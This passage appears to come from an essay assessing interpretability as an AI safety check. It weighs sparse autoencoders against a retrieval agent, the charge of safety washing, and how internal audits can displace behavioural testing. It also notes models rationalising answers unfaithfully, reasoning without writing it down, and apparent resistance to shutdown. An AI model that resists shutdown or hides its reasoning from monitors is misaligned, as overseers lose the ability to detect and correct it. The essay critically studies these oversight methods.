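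*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) offers a more direct challenge, with a method that involves no training. It stores 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, together with the text around each one, and gives them to an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Given a new activation, the agent retrieves the most similar ones, guesses what their texts have in common, and builds a direction for that theme by averaging. It then subtracts the direction from the activation and searches again for the next theme.

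For each of several hundred passages, the researchers averaged the activations and asked every method for the five main concepts. The retrieval agent's answers covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the main content as the answers from an SAE and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). The SAE was trained on about a billion activations, nearly forty times as many as the agent had stored. On this evidence, the SAE may be a compressed and partly damaged copy of its training data.

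The test has weaknesses. It used only one model, and a language model did the scoring. The agent did badly on summaries of congressional bills until the researchers added legal documents to its store, which they could do because they knew what the test contained. Someone auditing a model for an unknown fault wouldn't know which documents were missing. Anyone can find a passage's main concepts by reading it, but an auditor needs to discover something about the model that the text doesn't reveal, and this experiment didn't measure that.

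Supporters of the discovery claim drew the distinction after seeing which experiments had failed, so they can explain an SAE's loss by saying the concept was already known. A fair test would define discovery tasks beforehand as those where nobody tells the investigator what to look for. Investigators would use an SAE, a retrieval agent, an SAE with a random dictionary, or a language model that only reads transcripts, each with the same time and computing budget. Some of the models they audit would have no planted fault, and researchers would count both confirmed findings and false alarms. If SAEs found nothing that the other methods missed, the claim would be wrong for auditing, whatever its value for studying headlines.

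### Safety washing and false assurance

In May 2024, Casper suggested that Anthropic's interpretability research might be safety washing. He was worried about its effect on people outside the field. He thought the company's headline claims, such as that SAEs "produce interpretable features for large models", went further than its experiments. The paper did not discuss earlier work on interpretability illusions, and Anthropic did not submit such papers to peer review, which might have caught the omission. Casper also pointed to a policy memo from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the problem that AI models are black boxes.

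Some readers thought Casper was blaming the wrong people. Anthropic's paper admitted its researchers couldn't properly evaluate their features, and Olah told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. One reader said the firm had simply lied to governments. Casper agreed that these points were basically fair but still thought broad claims had contributed to the misunderstanding.

The charge is partly about motive, which experiments can't settle, but Anthropic's later conduct gives the charge little support. Its researchers have published the failure rate of attribution graphs and the errors of NLAs, and have used internal checks to question a flattering test result for one of their own models. A company that wanted interpretability only for its image would have little reason to do this. Still, Anthropic decides which findings outsiders see, and no published finding of this kind has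 stopped a release. Giving outside evaluators access to the weights could reduce suspicion more than publishing further papers would.

People can overestimate a tool even when everyone involved is honest. Nanda told Wiblin that nobody should expect interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but that he would be glad to have a moderately reliable detector to use alongside other safeguards. He also gave the ROME method as an example of how a popular result can mislead. ROME edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get there. But researchers later found that mentioning the tower and then asking where Barack Obama was born could also produce "Rome". The edit had apparently added a very strong new signal that overrode the old fact instead of replacing it.

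Even an audit of model internals that catches some dangerous models can increase risk if it leads a company to do less behavioural testing. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and behavioural tests catch half of those, so that 5% of all models are dangerous and slip through. An audit that independently catches a quarter of the dangerous models lowers this to 3.75%. But if the company responds to clean audits by testing less, so that the tests catch only 30%, the figure rises to 5.25%. With these numbers, the audit does net harm once the tests catch less than a third of dangerous models. Money for audits should therefore not come out of the budget for behavioural testing.

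### When written reasoning reveals less

Much of the case against resource-intensive tools for studying a model's internals is that reading its written reasoning takes little effort and often works, as it did when DeepMind investigated Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown. In 2025 Nanda called being able to read this reasoning remarkably convenient but very fragile. He described experiments in which a model asked to compare two things gave inconsistent answers when their order was reversed. Each time it wrote a plausible argument for its answer without mentioning the order.

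Reading a model's written reasoning has become less useful as a check, because recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The expected benefit of research on internal checks is roughly the chance that it produces a working check, multiplied by the harm that check would prevent. Less readable reasoning increases the harm a working check would prevent, because other safeguards will miss more, but it doesn't make the research more likely to succeed. If the chance of success is 10% and the harm prevented doubles, the expected benefit also doubles, but the chance of failure is still 90%.

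The same trend makes it more urgent to keep models' written reasoning readable, which Nanda also wants, and to use it while it is available. When a model writes down its reason for an action, researchers can hide that text from a tool that reads the model's internals and see whether the tool finds the same reason. They will have fewer such cases to test against if models stop writing their reasons down.
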